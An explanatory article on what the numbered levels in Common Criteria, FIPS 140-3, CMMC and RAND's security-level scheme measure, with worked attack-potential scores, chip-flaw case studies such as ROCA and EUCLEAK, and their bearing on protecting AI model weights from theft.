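# What the levels in security certification schemes measure, and which measure suits AI model weights

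## What a security level can record

Security certification lets people rely on protections they cannot inspect for themselves. An assessor checks a product, computer system or organisation against published requirements, and a certificate records the result. Many schemes sort the results into numbered levels, so that a buyer or regulator can ask for "Level 2" or "Level 3" without listing the requirements. Different schemes use similar numbers for quite different things, so anyone choosing a level for something new, such as the weights of an advanced AI model, needs to know what the number describes.

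Level 3 means different things in different security schemes. FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the components that perform encryption and hold the keys. Its Level 3 is the third of "four increasing, qualitative levels of security", according to *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019). The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's scheme for its contractors. Its Level 3 adds 24 requirements for protecting sensitive government information, according to *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), the rule in the online edition of US federal regulations. In Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT products, Evaluation Assurance Level 3 (EAL3) is titled "methodically tested and checked". RAND (2024), a US research organisation,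 proposed a scale for AI companies in which Security Level 3 (SL3) means a system that can probably stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee.

So "Level 3" may describe a piece of hardware, a contractor's obligations, an examination or an attacker. An AI company could keep its encryption keys in a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 module, buy a firewall with an EAL3 certificate and pass a CMMC Level 3 assessment, and still not have reached SL3. CMMC Level 3 is one of about forty measures that RAND lists for SL3.

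### Who takes part in a certification

Most schemes have four parties. The developer builds or runs the thing being examined. The assessor, or evaluator, examines it. A certifying body reviews the assessor's findings and issues the certificate. The relying party, often a customer, uses the certificate to make a decision, such as whether to buy a firewall or award a contract. A scheme may also have an accreditation body, which decides who is qualified to assess. CMMC has exactly one accreditation body at a time, under contract to the Department of Defense.

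One party can fill two of these roles. At CMMC Level 1 the contractor assesses its own systems, while at Level 3 the department's assessors examine them, so the relying party is also the examiner. Common Criteria spreads the roles across borders. Agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's federal information security office, contributed to the 2022 version, and member nations have agreed to recognise one another's certificates.

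An assessment can also test for more than one thing. The CMMC rule defines it as testing whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". An assessor can establish fairly quickly that a monitoring tool is switched on, but needs longer to establish that it works as designed, and longer still to establish that a competent intruder would set it off. In security, "assurance" means the grounds for this kind of confidence. It is distinct from strength, since a strong lock that nobody has tested gives little assurance, and a thorough test can give a great deal of assurance that a lock is mediocre.

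RAND's scale has no assessors or certificates, and RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Strictly speaking, then, the scale is not a certification scheme, but it is included here because it is the only one of the four designed with model weights in mind.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including research or data collection. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids all of these costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running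 it in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer cannot monitor what the model does on those computers or cut off the user's access.

Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can replace a stolen password, because these work only as long as somebody accepts them, but weights run on anyone's suitable machine. The developer still has the original, may not notice the copy, and cannot recall it once it has spread. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, as already "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

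A card issuer can tolerate some fraud and learn from it which protections work. With model weights, the first serious failure may be the only one that matters, so anyone relying on a certificate needs good grounds for confidence beforehand. The buyer of a firewall relies on its certificate and suffers if it is wrong, whereas the parties relying on a certificate for weights include people whom a stolen model might harm, who need not be the developer's customers. RAND gives a similar reason for proposing levels. It argues that letting every organisation define its own security needs is reasonable where the organisation mainly bears its own losses, but becomes a problem where its security has consequences for society at large.

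Weights form a single digital object, terabytes in size for leading models, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. This makes weights much easier to protect than research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level idea to the techniques behind AI models, which are found in source code, in documents and in people's heads. An employee can sometimes give these techniques away in a short conversation.

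### The four parts of a levelled scheme

Safes illustrate how a levelled scheme fits together, because insurers, governments and standards committees have graded them in several incompatible ways. The number in "Level 3 safe" could record the value of the contents an insurer would cover in it, the thickness of its steel, or how thoroughly somebody inspected it before it left the factory. It could also record what kind of burglar the safe resists, and for how many minutes of work.

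Each of these belongs to a different part of a scheme. The *selection rule* determines which level a case requires. For example, jewels above a certain value need a Level 3 safe. The *required measures* are the protections a safe must have at that level, such as a specified thickness of steel. The *evidence requirement* is what the maker must show, and to whom, before the safe can be labelled with that level. The *resistance claim* is the statement that a safe at that level withstands attackers of a stated kind.

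Every levelled scheme has a place for all four, but the level number usually indicates only one. The others may be fixed (the same at every level), loose (stated only in general terms) or empty (not stated).

Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) has all four parts in one document. It adopts the European safe standard, EN 1143-1, and adds two annexes of Malaysia's own. In the European text the grade names the resistance claim. A testing team attacks the safe and adds up a score in resistance units:

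resistance value = sum of (tool coefficient × minutes of use) + sum of basic values

The coefficient is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes make the burglar more likely to be caught. The basic value is added once to account for the difficulty of obtaining, carrying and knowing how to use the tool. A Grade III safe must score at least 80 units before the team makes a roughly hand-sized hole and 120 before the team gains complete access. Leaving basic values aside, 120 units is 24 minutes with a tool of coefficient 5, or less than three and a half minutes with one of coefficient 35. The grade therefore reflects a trade-off between time, stealth and equipment rather than a fixed length of time. According to the standard's introduction, real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test.

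The other parts of the European standard are less detailed. It requires some measures (anchoring for lighter safes, better locks at higher grades, and provision for an alarm cable from Grade III), but its table of grades gives no steel thickness, and a manufacturer may use any material that survives the attack. The core evidence requirement is the same at every grade. The manufacturer hands over detailed drawings, and a team leader, a timekeeper and operatives choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score.

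The European scale has no rule for selecting a grade, but two Malaysian annexes each add one. One annex relates the grades to insured value and gives Grade V as the usual requirement for an international bank. The other relates them to the secrecy of government documents and recommends Grades 4 and 5 for papers marked "secret". It also sets a minimum of half a centimetre of steel, which the European committee did not require. A government could thus attach two selection rules to a scale that others had built for another purpose, without changing what a tested safe withstands.

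Because the parts can vary separately, two safes can rank in a different order depending on which part is used to rank them. American insurers have long used classes B and C, which depend only on construction, according to the locksmith's guide *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*. A C-class safe has a steel door at least an inch thick and a body at least half an inch thick. The testing company Underwriters Laboratories gives its Residential Security Container rating to a safe whose door has resisted five minutes of attack in a test. Suppose one safe has an inch-thick door but is untested, and another has a half-inch door that passed the five-minute test. The first ranks higher if they are ranked by door thickness, but lower if they are ranked by test evidence. Neither ranking shows which safe would resist attack longer, since the thick door may have a poor lock.

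Resistance alone can produce the same reversal if the burglar changes. The US General Services Administration (GSA) approves containers for government use, and the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives the protection that each class offers:

| GSA class | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-W (weapons only) | 10 minutes | no requirement | no requirement |
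| 6 (classified papers) | no requirement | 30 minutes | 20 hours |

Covert entry leaves traces that only an expert inspection would find, and surreptitious entry leaves none. The Class 5-W cabinet is the better choice against a thief with a crowbar, but Class 6 is much better against a spy who wants to photograph the papers and leave everything as it was. Despite its higher number, Class 6 is weaker than ordinary Class 5, which provides all the same protection plus ten minutes against forced entry.

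Grading the security of weights raises the same difficulty, since an outside hacker and a bribed engineer would gain access in different ways. RAND puts attackers on a single scale by defining each class as having all the capabilities of the classes below it. How informative an SL number can be depends partly on how well real attackers fit that ordering.

### The four schemes

The level number is usually described as recording something different in each of the four schemes: the evidence in Common Criteria, the protective measures in FIPS 140-3, the selection rule in CMMC, and the resistance claim in RAND's scheme.

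| Scheme | Who runs it | What it grades | Levels | What the level measures, on the usual account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Government agencies of the countries in a mutual-recognition agreement | IT products | 7 (EAL1 to EAL7) | How deeply evaluators examined the product |
| FIPS 140-3 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Cryptographic modules | 4 | How strong the module's protections are |
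| CMMC | US Department of Defense | Contractors' information systems | 3 | How sensitive the information is |
| RAND's security levels | RAND, as published advice without certificates | Systems that hold AI model weights | 5 (SL1 to SL5) | Which class of attacker the system should stop |

There are reasons to doubt that the division is so clean. EAL3 mainly describes testing, but Common Criteria also ties it to resistance against attackers of a stated strength. CMMC looks like a measure of sensitivity under the eCFR rule, because defence officials choose a contract's level by the type of information involved. But a contractor has to meet that level before being awarded the contract, and *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, a briefing from the defence-industry security group ND-ISAC, describes the model as measuring "the implementation of cybersecurity requirements". The next four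 sections test the usual account of each scheme in turn, starting with Common Criteria.

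## Common Criteria: how deeply a product was examined

A Common Criteria evaluation begins with the Security Target, a document that the developer writes. It defines the Target of Evaluation, which is the product or part of a product that the evaluators will examine. It also sets out the threats the product should withstand, the environment in which customers will use it, its security functions, and the evidence that the evaluators will receive. Developers usually take much of this from a Protection Profile, a published template for one type of product, such as smart cards.

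The developer then hires an accredited laboratory. The evaluators check the Security Target, read the design documents and user guidance, test the product and try to break into it. They report to a national certifying body, which issues the certificate and a public summary. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time at months or even years. The certificate covers one fixed configuration of the product, but the developer can have minor changes added in a "maintenance update" without a new evaluation.

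The developer pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Janovsky and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, and outsiders can't easily check for leniency because laboratories often keep their test steps, tools and results confidential. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) leaves less room for leniency because it fixes what the developer must submit and what the evaluators must do with it. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) repeats the usual account that the EAL describes "the depth and rigor of an evaluation".

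### From EAL1 to EAL7

Each level keeps the requirements of the level below or replaces them with stricter ones. This table condenses the lists in the 2022 edition of Common Criteria:

| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Control of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of the interfaces | Evaluators test the product against its description | Unique label for the product |
| EAL2 | Basic design, security architecture | Developer supplies its own test results, evaluators confirm a sample | Version control, secure delivery |
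| EAL3 | More detailed design | Fuller coverage, tests based on the design | Security of the development site, defined life cycle |
| EAL4 | Modular design, source code | As EAL3 | More automation, defined development tools |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design, well-structured code | Tests of individual modules | Version control extends to the development tools |
| EAL6 | Formal model of security policies, all code mapped to the design | Rigorous coverage | Evidence that site security is sufficient |
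| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design | Evaluators confirm all the developer's tests | Measurable life cycle |

Evaluators can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. They take the product as a customer would receive it, compare its behaviour with its documentation and search public sources for known weaknesses. EAL2 requires the developer's cooperation, but it should not demand more effort than good commercial practice already involves. At EAL3 the evaluators also examine how the developer works, including how it protects the product from tampering during development.

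EAL4 is the lowest level at which evaluators see source code, or the equivalent design files for hardware. The developer provides all the security-relevant code, and the evaluators study a subset of it. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level a developer can likely afford for an existing product line. A company that wants EAL5 will probably have to design the product for it from the start.

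The higher levels put requirements on the product as well as on the evidence. EAL5 requires a modular design with well-structured internals, and EAL6 requires one that is layered and "minimally complex", because evaluators cannot thoroughly analyse a complicated program. Simple code also tends to contain fewer mistakes, so at these levels, requirements meant to help evaluators probably make the product itself more secure.

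The other change is in the language of the design documents. Up to EAL4, the developer may describe the product in ordinary prose. EAL5 requires a semi-formal description, which restricts how the writer can combine terms. A formal description adds rules of inference, so that people can prove statements about the design. EAL6 requires a formal model of selected security policies, and EAL7 also requires a formal specification. Janovsky and colleagues cite work by Bernhard Beckert and others, which points out that the high levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation.

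EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. A device that lets data flow in only one direction might qualify, but the software that runs an AI company's data centre has far too many functions.

None of the seven levels requires the developer to have a procedure for fixing flaws reported after a product's release. Common Criteria defines this requirement separately, as ALC_FLR, and developers often add it voluntarily. They can add components to a level or strengthen existing ones, but they can't remove any. A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", marks the addition without showing what it is.

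The levels have outlasted several editions of the standard. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international version of the document that defines them, has been withdrawn, but its 2026 European successor keeps EAL1 to EAL7, according to the standards publisher iTeh (2026). The changeover from the 2017 edition of Common Criteria is still going on. Evaluations that follow certain protection profiles can start under that edition until 31 December 2026, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

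### What two EAL4 products have in common

Suppose a firewall and an encrypted disk drive both hold EAL4 certificates. The evaluators examined the same types of document and ran the same types of test for both. The claim in the firewall's Security Target is that it blocks forbidden network traffic, and the claim in the drive's is that a thief can't read the disk. Neither certificate is a reason to rely on the product to do the other's job. In terms of the four parts of a levelled scheme, the EAL fixes the evidence requirement, while the developer or the author of a protection profile chooses most of the required measures.

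The developer also chooses the evaluation's assumptions, which can matter more than the level. Janovsky and colleagues cite Jonathan Shapiro's study of a version of Microsoft Windows that held an EAL4 certificate in 2004. The evaluation assumed that the users were well managed and not hostile to one another. That might be true of a small office with a good administrator, but not of a computer connected to the internet.

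The evaluation of one certified network camera treated the network interface as always trusted, on the grounds that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the local network. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably did not test that interface. They also report anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately narrow the Target of Evaluation because that is easier than fixing the parts they leave out.

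Common Criteria evaluations typically assume that administrators always follow the product's security policies, according to the standard's definition of an administrator, reproduced in *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025). This is a reasonable simplification for a firewall, since somebody has to be able to configure it. But an AI company that wants to stop a disloyal employee from copying its weights can't make that assumption, because the employee may be an administrator. Even if the company bought certified products for every part of its system, each Security Target might exclude attacks by that employee.

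### An attacker inside the evidence scale

Each EAL also includes a vulnerability analysis component, AVA_VAN, which has its own scale from 1 to 5. Evaluators must look for weaknesses and then attack the product as an attacker of a stated strength would. Common Criteria calls this strength the attack potential.

| EAL | Vulnerability analysis | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
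| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2, EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6, EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

The search for weaknesses becomes more thorough as the AVA_VAN level rises. The evaluators' handbook, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), expects evaluators at the two lowest levels to know what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3, they should also search conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3, they follow up anything that concerns them, such as an interface that looks needlessly complicated. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they plan the analysis in advance and work through all the design evidence.

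When the evaluators find a possible attack, they score the effort it takes:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge of the product + window of opportunity + equipment

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
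| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is the kind that a developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals hold "critical" knowledge. An "easy" window means that the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it. The evaluators compare the total with these bands:

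| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 and above |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and above |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

An encrypted storage device might reveal its key after an unusual series of commands. Discovering this takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4) and a manual that the manufacturer releases only under a non-disclosure agreement (3). Carrying out the attack takes an afternoon with the device (1) and an ordinary laptop (0). The total is 14, so the attack is rated Moderate. The device can pass at EAL4, which requires resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers, but it fails at EAL5. A developer who wants EAL4 can therefore leave the weakness in place. The methodology calls such weaknesses "residual vulnerabilities".

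If someone published a program that performs the attack automatically, a layman could download it and use it the same day, without the manual. Only the point for access would remain, and with a score of 1 the device would fail at every level, even though neither the device nor its certificate had changed. Common Criteria acknowledges that freely distributed tools can take the place of expertise. An AI model that could find the weakness for its user would also lower the score.

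The methodology's example is guessing a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs of the minimum length. The system forbids the 14 that run straight up or down, such as 3456, which leaves 5,026. On average an attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. A lock-out rule limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. A layman can do it with no special equipment or knowledge, so the attack scores 1 point and the product fails.

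These scores are less exact than they look. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and allows certifying bodies to adjust them for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has done this for one type of hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which has its own table of points and its own ranges. Evaluators often estimate what an attack would take without carrying it out in full. They leave out weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself and may miss the effect of combining two weaknesses that each look hard to exploit alone.

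The table also works poorly for insiders. An attack that takes an expert (6) two weeks (2), with easy access (1), standard equipment (0) and critical design knowledge (11), scores 20, which counts as High. For one of the few employees who already have that knowledge, the 11 points no longer apply, and the attack scores 9, which counts as Basic. The table's score measures how hard the attack is for an outsider, and anyone grading the security of model weights would also want the insider's score.

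The EAL is still mainly a measure of examination. AVA_VAN is only one of the 24 components of EAL4, and three of the six steps up the scale (those to EAL2, EAL3 and EAL7) add scrutiny without requiring resistance to stronger attackers. A buyer who compares products only by EAL can end up with the one that only has to resist weaker attackers. For example, a developer can replace AVA_VAN.3 in EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, as makers of smart cards and electronic passports often have. The product must then resist attackers with High potential, whereas a product with a plain EAL5 certificate must resist only those with Moderate potential.

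### Europe's levels and America's profiles

European law has made the attacker component decisive. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a framework for certification schemes with three assurance levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high", and describes the upper two partly by the type of attacker. A "substantial" certificate should mean that the product limits the risk from attackers with limited skills and resources, and a "high" one that it limits the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

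EUCC, the first scheme under the Act, uses Common Criteria and has been issuing certificates since 2025. It does not offer the "basic" level. A product with AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 counts as "substantial", and one with AVA_VAN.3 or above counts as "high". The rest of the EAL does not affect the level. A plain EAL3 product is therefore "substantial" because EAL3 includes AVA_VAN.2, and a plain EAL4 product is "high" because EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3.

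The threshold for "high" is lower than the Act's language suggests. AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance only to attacks that score below 14 points. The invented attack on the storage device scored exactly 14, so the device could hold a "high" certificate and still be broken by one expert with a laptop and three weeks. Most people would not call that a state-of-the-art attack by someone with significant resources. A buyer who cares about such attackers has to check the AVA_VAN number as well as the "high" label.

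The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Act on 20 January 2026, and it was still a draft at the start of December. The public dispute has been about suppliers. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that member states have dropped a plan to let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and attributes the change to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Regulators will concentrate on individual companies and keep the power to ban dangerous equipment, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). The 2019 levels remain in force until the EU adopts a new law.

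The United States, by contrast, stopped using EALs. Its national scheme, which the National Security Agency runs, now accepts only products that conform exactly to an approved protection profile. Each profile sets the security functions for a type of product and the tests that evaluators must perform, so there is no level to choose.

The American officials had several complaints about EALs. Vendors could write their own claims, so two products at the same level were hard to compare. Evaluators had wide discretion, so two laboratories might examine the same product differently. The higher levels required so much paperwork that a product could be out of date before its certificate arrived. A fixed list of tests is quicker, and a second laboratory can repeat it. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria includes this approach as "exact conformance", which forbids an evaluation from going beyond the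 profile, so a vendor who follows such a profile can't add components to earn a plus sign.

The drawback is a shallower examination. American profiles typically require little design evidence and no source code, and they usually set vulnerability analysis at the lowest AVA_VAN level. Because of the disagreement, member countries have since 2014 generally recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or where the product follows a jointly agreed profile. European countries have a separate arrangement for the higher levels.

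Under the American approach, a profile for "systems that store model weights" would stop each AI company from choosing its own assumptions, which was the problem with the camera. But the people writing the profile would have to know which functions and tests to include. Experts have only a few years of experience with securing the weights of advanced AI models, compared with decades of products and attacks to learn from for firewalls. A fixed list of tests also can't include an attack that its writers did not think of.

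### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

If a deeper examination finds more flaws before release, products with higher EALs should have fewer flaws afterwards. Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University ran the largest test of this. They wrote software that collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, along with more than 10,000 documents. The software identified each certificate's level and components, then matched the products by name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

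The software found at least one published vulnerability for 362 of the certificates, or about 7%. To compare vulnerabilities with levels, the researchers counted only those that became public while the certificate was valid. They calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 (the product with the higher level always has fewer or milder flaws) to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| What the evaluation required | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
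|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Version control of the product | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products with higher EALs did not tend to have fewer flaws. The correlation of −0.02 is too small to distinguish from chance, and the others in that column are not much stronger. Products with higher EALs did tend to have less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call this relationship strong, which seems overstated, since a correlation of −0.28 means that the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. AVA_VAN has a slightly stronger correlation than the EAL as a whole, but so does version control, and the differences are too small to show that a measure of attackers predicts security better than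 a measure of paperwork.

Even the link with severity may have causes other than the evaluation. A company that can afford EAL5 may employ better engineers, and its product may be simpler to begin with. Popular products attract more researchers, who then report more flaws. The database is also incomplete, and the matching software treated every part of a product as evaluated, although the certificate might cover only some parts. Treating the whole product as evaluated would be an error in a study of laboratories, but it suits a study of what certificates are worth, because most customers use the whole product.

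A bigger limitation is that the comparison leaves out smart cards, which hold many of the highest certificates, so it provides little evidence about the top of the scale. The researchers found only two distinct smart-card vulnerabilities in the database, affecting 23 certificates, and concluded that the industry doesn't use the database as its main way of reporting flaws.

Its findings about the rest of the certification process are less ambiguous. The most common weaknesses in certified products, such as programs that write past the end of a block of memory, are similar to those in open-source software. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate, although some of those products may have included a fix. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update, three years after certification,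 fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Another changed the instructions so that users would leave a vulnerable feature switched off.

### Two failures in highly rated chips

The flaw known as ROCA was in a software library by the German chipmaker Infineon, which generated keys for the RSA encryption system. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work them out from the public key, which is their product, can impersonate the owner. To save time, Infineon's library chose only primes of the form

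p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random whole numbers. Relatively few primes have this form. An attacker could exploit the pattern to find the two primes behind a key of a common length at a practical cost, using nothing but the public key. The attacker never had to touch the chip.

Researchers in Brno, two of whom also co-wrote *sec-certs*, published the flaw in 2017. It had been present since at least 2012 in chips certified at EAL5+. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to it and found another 119 that referred to those 16, mostly because one product contained another.

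These connections made the damage hard to trace, and the certificate for each component did not list the systems that depended on it. In June 2017 an official memo warned EU governments about two affected products, but it named the company that assembled them, not the chip's maker. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government learned that its cards were vulnerable only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

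In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw in another Infineon library, which produced digital signatures. The duration of one step in the calculation varied slightly with a secret value, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. Roche could open a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts, and recover its secret key with a few minutes of measurements. He could then use the key to make a copy of the device. The attack required physical possession of the device, considerable expertise and about €10,000 of equipment.

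By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. But these were not 80 independent searches, because a laboratory evaluating a product that contains a certified chip normally relies on the chip's existing certificate. An early mistake can therefore pass from one evaluation to the next.

Defenders of certification reply that an evaluation lowers risk but was never meant to eliminate it. A certificate records that competent people looked for attacks up to a stated level of difficulty, using the methods of the time, and found none that worked. It doesn't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Defenders can also say that evaluations find flaws that developers fix before release. Laboratories keep these findings confidential, so the public hears mainly about the flaws they miss.

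This defence is at least partly fair to the evaluators who missed ROCA, because the method of exploiting those primes was new. It is weaker for EUCLEAK, because the evaluators' handbook lists attacks that measure timing and electromagnetic emissions among those to consider, and researchers had published similar attacks on other certified chips in the years before. One of these, Minerva, affected a smart card whose cryptographic library had a secure set of functions and a fast set without the same protection. The library's Security Target described the difference, and the card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake.

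The public certification documents helped the Minerva researchers find the cause, and they help users find out which other products share a flaw. This benefit comes after the flaw is known. Estonia could suspend the affected identity certificates and issue new ones. The maker of the YubiKey could move new devices to a different library, but a developer whose weights leaked through such a flaw could not fix the problem in a similar way.

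## FIPS 140-3: how strong a module's protections are

Infineon's chips are mainly for holding keys. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The common encryption methods are public, so keeping the data secret depends on keeping the key secret. The cryptographic modules graded under FIPS 140-3 include smart cards, rack-mounted appliances and software libraries.

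US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information generally have to use modules that meet the standard. A module's vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test it. The laboratory reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the programme issues the certificate.

A module's FIPS 140-3 level describes how well it guards its keys and controls who can use them, not how well it encrypts data. A Level 1 module and a Level 4 module might both use AES, the US government's standard cipher, with keys of the same length. According to ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, the cryptographic techniques "are identical over the four security levels".

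FIPS 140-3 is a short document that adopts the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and changes some of its annexes. According to atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and ISO standards*, ISO tried to keep that edition close to NIST's own drafts. One of those drafts, *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), explains several of the rules, but NIST later retired it, and the final standard differs from it in places.

### The boundary and the eleven areas

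Every certificate covers what is inside a defined perimeter, called the cryptographic boundary. For a hardware module, the boundary might be the surface of a chip or a metal case. For a software module, it encloses a set of files and the copy of the program running in memory. A hybrid module combines software with a separate piece of hardware.

NIST's draft requires the boundary to contain every function and component that matters to security. The vendor can exempt a part inside it by showing that the part has no effect on security. A narrow boundary leaves less to protect and test, so vendors are tempted to narrow it, as they are with a Common Criteria Target of Evaluation.

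The laboratory rates the module in eleven areas. This table condenses a summary by the testing laboratory atsec:

| Area | What it covers | What changes from Level 1 to Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Module specification | The boundary, the parts and the approved algorithms | Very little |
| Interfaces | Every route for data into and out of the module | A protected channel from Level 3 |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who can do what | From no authentication to multi-factor |
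| Software and firmware security | Detection of altered code | Stronger checks |
| Operational environment | The operating system around a software module | Access control and an audit log at Level 2, nothing further above it |
| Physical security | Protection against opening, probing and extreme conditions | From ordinary parts to a protective envelope |
| Non-invasive security | Attacks that measure power use or emissions | From documentation to laboratory tests |
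| Security parameter management | Creating, moving, storing and erasing keys and passwords | Stricter rules for entering keys by hand |
| Self-tests | Checks that the module runs on itself | Very little |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, testing and delivery | More evidence and more automation |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Anything the other areas leave out | Testable requirements at Level 4 |

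### Three areas from Level 1 to Level 4

| Level | Physical security | Operator authentication | Software integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | None required | Any approved check |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, opaque covering | By role | Keyed code or digital signature |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating, tamper response on covers and doors | By individual identity | Digital signature |
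| 4 | Tamper response over the whole enclosure, protection from induced faults | By identity, with more than one factor | Digital signature |

**Physical security.** At Level 1, someone with a screwdriver can open the module and leave no trace. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that an intruder has to break, or locks that are hard to pick. Inspecting the seals can reveal an intrusion afterwards, but the seals don't stop the intruder from taking the keys.

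At Level 3, opening a cover or door makes the module erase its unencrypted keys. Any ventilation holes need a bend or barrier that keeps out a probe. An intruder who drills through a solid wall of the case might still avoid setting off the detection on the covers, so Level 4 extends detection to the whole enclosure. FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, gives the example of a flexible plastic sheet printed with a winding electrical conductor. Cutting, drilling or dissolving the sheet breaks the circuit, and the module immediately erases the keys.

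An attacker can also try to make the module malfunction and reveal a key without breaking into the case, by making it very hot or cold or feeding it the wrong voltage. FIPS 140-2 dealt with this only at Level 4, where the vendor could either build in sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys, or have the module tested at temperatures from −100 to +200 °C. FIPS 140-3 offers the same choice at Level 3 and requires the sensors at Level 4.

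**Operator authentication.** A Level 1 module can let an operator select a role, such as the "crypto officer" who loads the keys, without any proof. At Level 2 the operator has to prove a right to the role, but five administrators could share one password. Level 3 requires the module to identify each of them, so the owner can withdraw one person's access without affecting the others. Level 4 adds another factor, so the operator might need a password and a physical token, or a token and a fingerprint.

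FIPS 140-2 also set a minimum strength for authentication, which was the same at every level. A random guess had to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, and all the guesses possible in one minute had to have less than a one-in-100,000 chance together. A random six-digit PIN just fails, because its odds are exactly one in a million. A seven-digit PIN passes if the module allows fewer than 100 guesses a minute:

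100 guesses ÷ 10,000,000 possible PINs = 1 in 100,000

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore changed whom the module identified, without making the password any harder to guess.

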